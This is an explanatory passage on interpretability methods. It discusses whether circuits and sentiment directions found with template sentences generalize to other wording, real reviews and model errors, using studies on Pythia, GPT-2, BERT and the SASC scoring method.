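Yao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a circuit can generalize. They studied the same grammatical task as Wu and colleagues. Using only sentences like "The key to the cabinet", they found a circuit in Pythia-1b with one attention head and 18 neurons (individual units inside MLPs). Patching it produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject from singular to plural. It produced 78% to 89% of the effect on three other sentence types, and 82% on 80 examples from Wikipedia text. But the circuit failed when the template had an added adverb.

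These results don't directly contradict those of Wu and colleagues, who looked for differences between templates in smaller models and compared lists of connections. Yao and colleagues instead tested whether one circuit still controlled the output. They chose its parts partly by hand and don't regard it as the whole mechanism. Together, the two studies suggest that whether a circuit generalizes depends on the model, the task and the test, so researchers have to check each case.

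### Reproducing the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of the original indirect object sentences wrong, so its mistakes hardly affect an average. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) counted these mistakes separately. They found that the 26-head circuit almost always agreed with the full model when the model chose the right name, but usually failed to reproduce the model's errors, giving the right name instead.

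The team then searched for parts of the model that would bring the errors back. They added 63 combinations of head and word position to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong:

| Agreement with the full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| When the model is wrong | 14.2% | 75.1% |

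Adding a similar number of randomly chosen parts reproduced only 17% to 41% of the errors. In a separate comparison, errors were still harder to reproduce than correct answers with similarly small margins, so small margins don't fully explain the difficulty.

Some of the errors depended on the object in the sentence, though the three-step explanation doesn't mention objects. The extension reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. In 107 of these, it switched to the right name when the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with the information from "snack".

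The test sentences came from the same 15 template families as the original study, so a change of wording can't explain why the circuit missed these errors. A circuit that produces the right label would be of little use to someone trying to find out why a classifier mislabels certain texts.

### From a film-review template to real reviews

Some explanations identify a direction in a model's activations rather than a circuit. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents sentiment. The activation at each word is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a set of weights that combines them into one number. If a direction represents sentiment, that number should be high for positive words and low for negative ones.

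The researchers used the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is" to search for a direction in the model's activations that represents sentiment. The adjective and verb were either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". The researchers tried several methods, including k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the direction from one to the other. Their most effective method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the direction until patching along it affects the output as much as possible.

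To test each direction, they patched only the part of the activation that lies along it. They did this first with new adjectives in the template, then with 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. These results are for Pythia-1.4b, in percent, where a shift of 100 means that the preference for a positive or negative answer has reversed with the same strength.

| Method | Shift, template | Shift, real reviews | Answers reversed, template | Answers reversed, real reviews |
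|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 109.8 | 47.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 71.1 | 30.8 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| K-means | 67.2 | 22.1 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Random direction | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

With the best method, about 43% of the shift and just over half of the reversals carried over to real reviews. With logistic regression or k-means, only about a fifth of the reversals carried over. A random direction had almost no effect on either kind of text, so the template did reveal something about how the model processes real reviews. But a researcher who tested only the template would have thought one direction controlled the answer completely.

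These figures probably overstate the direction's effect, because Tigges and colleagues report the best layer for each method and left out the 17% of real phrases that the model misclassified. Other differences between the two tests could have reduced the effect on real reviews. For example, sentiment in a real phrase may be spread over many words, while the template confines it to two.

Removing the direction had a larger effect than the reversal test, which isn't surprising because that test changed only one layer. In Pythia-2.8b, the team removed the direction at every word and in every layer, using only reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% on one-sentence reviews, where guessing would give 50%. The published version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds a test on longer reviews from the film site IMDB, where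 accuracy fell to 57%. The direction therefore seems necessary for most of the model's success on these reviews, even though changing it in one layer often isn't enough to reverse an answer.

The team had also noticed in template sentences that the model stores information about sentiment at commas and at words that have no sentiment of their own. This finding held in real reviews, where removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%.

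### Patterns that come from the data or the prompt

Natural text can be misleading too if it all comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what individual neurons in BERT's last layer represent. For each neuron, they collected the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most and looked for a pattern.

The top sentences for neuron 221 from Quora included several questions about the meaning of a song, such as one by Johnny Cash. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had looked at only one dataset could easily have settled on a simple but wrong explanation.

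Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across four datasets, the team found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They also tried directions chosen at random, with no reason to expect them to mean anything. Two people both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, 80% of those for neurons, and 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron represents the concept the pattern suggests.

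Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. First, BERT produces similar activations for similar sentences, so the top ten sentences tend to have something in common whichever direction the researcher picks. Second, each dataset covers only a small part of the language, so the top sentences differ between datasets. They recommend testing an explanation on several datasets. A template covers even less of the language than any of these datasets, so the same mistake is easier to make.

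The prompt can cause a similar problem. Cao and colleagues warned in 2022 that tests of factual knowledge by word prediction partly measure how well the prompt suits the model. A model may do better with a wording that resembles its training text, and it may give a different answer when the prompt uses another name for the same country. A researcher looking for where the model stores a fact may therefore find components that respond to the prompt's wording instead. This is a practical concern because rewording changes word predictions, as described earlier.

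### What an explanation has to predict

An explanation based on known examples should also predict what happens with new ones. In 2023, Singh and colleagues introduced a method called SASC, short for "summarize and score", that builds in such a test. It works for any component that takes in text and gives out a number:

1. Run many short phrases through the component and keep those with the strongest responses.
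2. Have a language model suggest an explanation of what the phrases have in common, such as "food".
3. Have a language model write new texts that fit the explanation and others that don't.
4. Run the new texts through the component and compare its responses.

If f(x) is the component's response to text x, the score of an explanation E is

score(E) = average f(x) for texts that fit E − average f(x) for texts that don't.

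An explanation that describes only a coincidence in the original phrases should score close to zero. But a high-scoring explanation may be incomplete. If the component responds to text about any food, "Italian food" can still score high, because the component responds to every text about Italian food. The score also doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses the component's output. Testing that requires patching or a knockout. A language model writes the new texts, so they may be less varied than natural text.

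The same approach can test an explanation that comes from a template. Suppose the researcher in the patching example concludes that the head passes on a restaurant's nationality, which then affects the sentiment score. If so, several other things should be true:

| Test | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Use "Italian" and "Mexican" in new templates. | Patching the head produces most of the filler effect there too. |
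| Try other nationalities, such as "Greek" and "Peruvian". | The head's output changes with them. |
| Try "the corner restaurant" and "a Mexican passport". | The head responds less, because the first has no nationality and the second has no restaurant. |
| Write sentences for which a rival explanation, such as word frequency, predicts a different result. | The head follows nationality, not frequency. |
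| Use sentences that the classifier mislabels. | The proposed circuit gives the same wrong labels. |
| Use real reviews from several sources. | Patching the head still changes the score in the expected direction. |

Before running the tests, the researcher should write down the predictions, including how large an effect would count as success, as a tester does with held-out templates. The test in the first row needs many templates because a filler's effect depends on the template. It also needs a comparison with new sentences from the original template, so that ordinary variation isn't mistaken for a failure to generalize.

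When a prediction fails, the researcher can sometimes revise the explanation instead of discarding it. If the head responds to "a Mexican passport" as strongly as to "a Mexican restaurant", the explanation was too narrow, and "nationality" may be a better description. If patching works in neutral sentences but not in complaints, the researcher can limit the claim to neutral sentences and look for a different mechanism in complaints.

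### When a narrow explanation is enough

An explanation can be correct even if it covers only a few sentences. Wang and colleagues compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where detailed knowledge of one species leads to discoveries about others. For example, finding backup heads in one model is enough to show other researchers that a knockout can be misleading, even if the circuit isn't universal.

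A circuit that explains a classifier's behavior on only one message can also be useful, for example to a developer who needs to know why the classifier fails on that message. Franco and colleagues trace circuits prompt by prompt to get this kind of detail. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of sentences for which a model uses the same circuit, instead of assuming that each task people recognize has a single circuit. Researchers would then have to test which sentences an explanation covers.

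The defense works only if the researcher states the scope and the explanation holds within it. For example, "attention heads that account for most of GPT-2 small's average preference for the right name in 15 templates" is a more accurate description than "the indirect object circuit", which suggests an explanation of how language models identify recipients in general. Even on those templates, the circuit doesn't fully explain the model's behavior, since it reproduces only about 15% of the model's errors.
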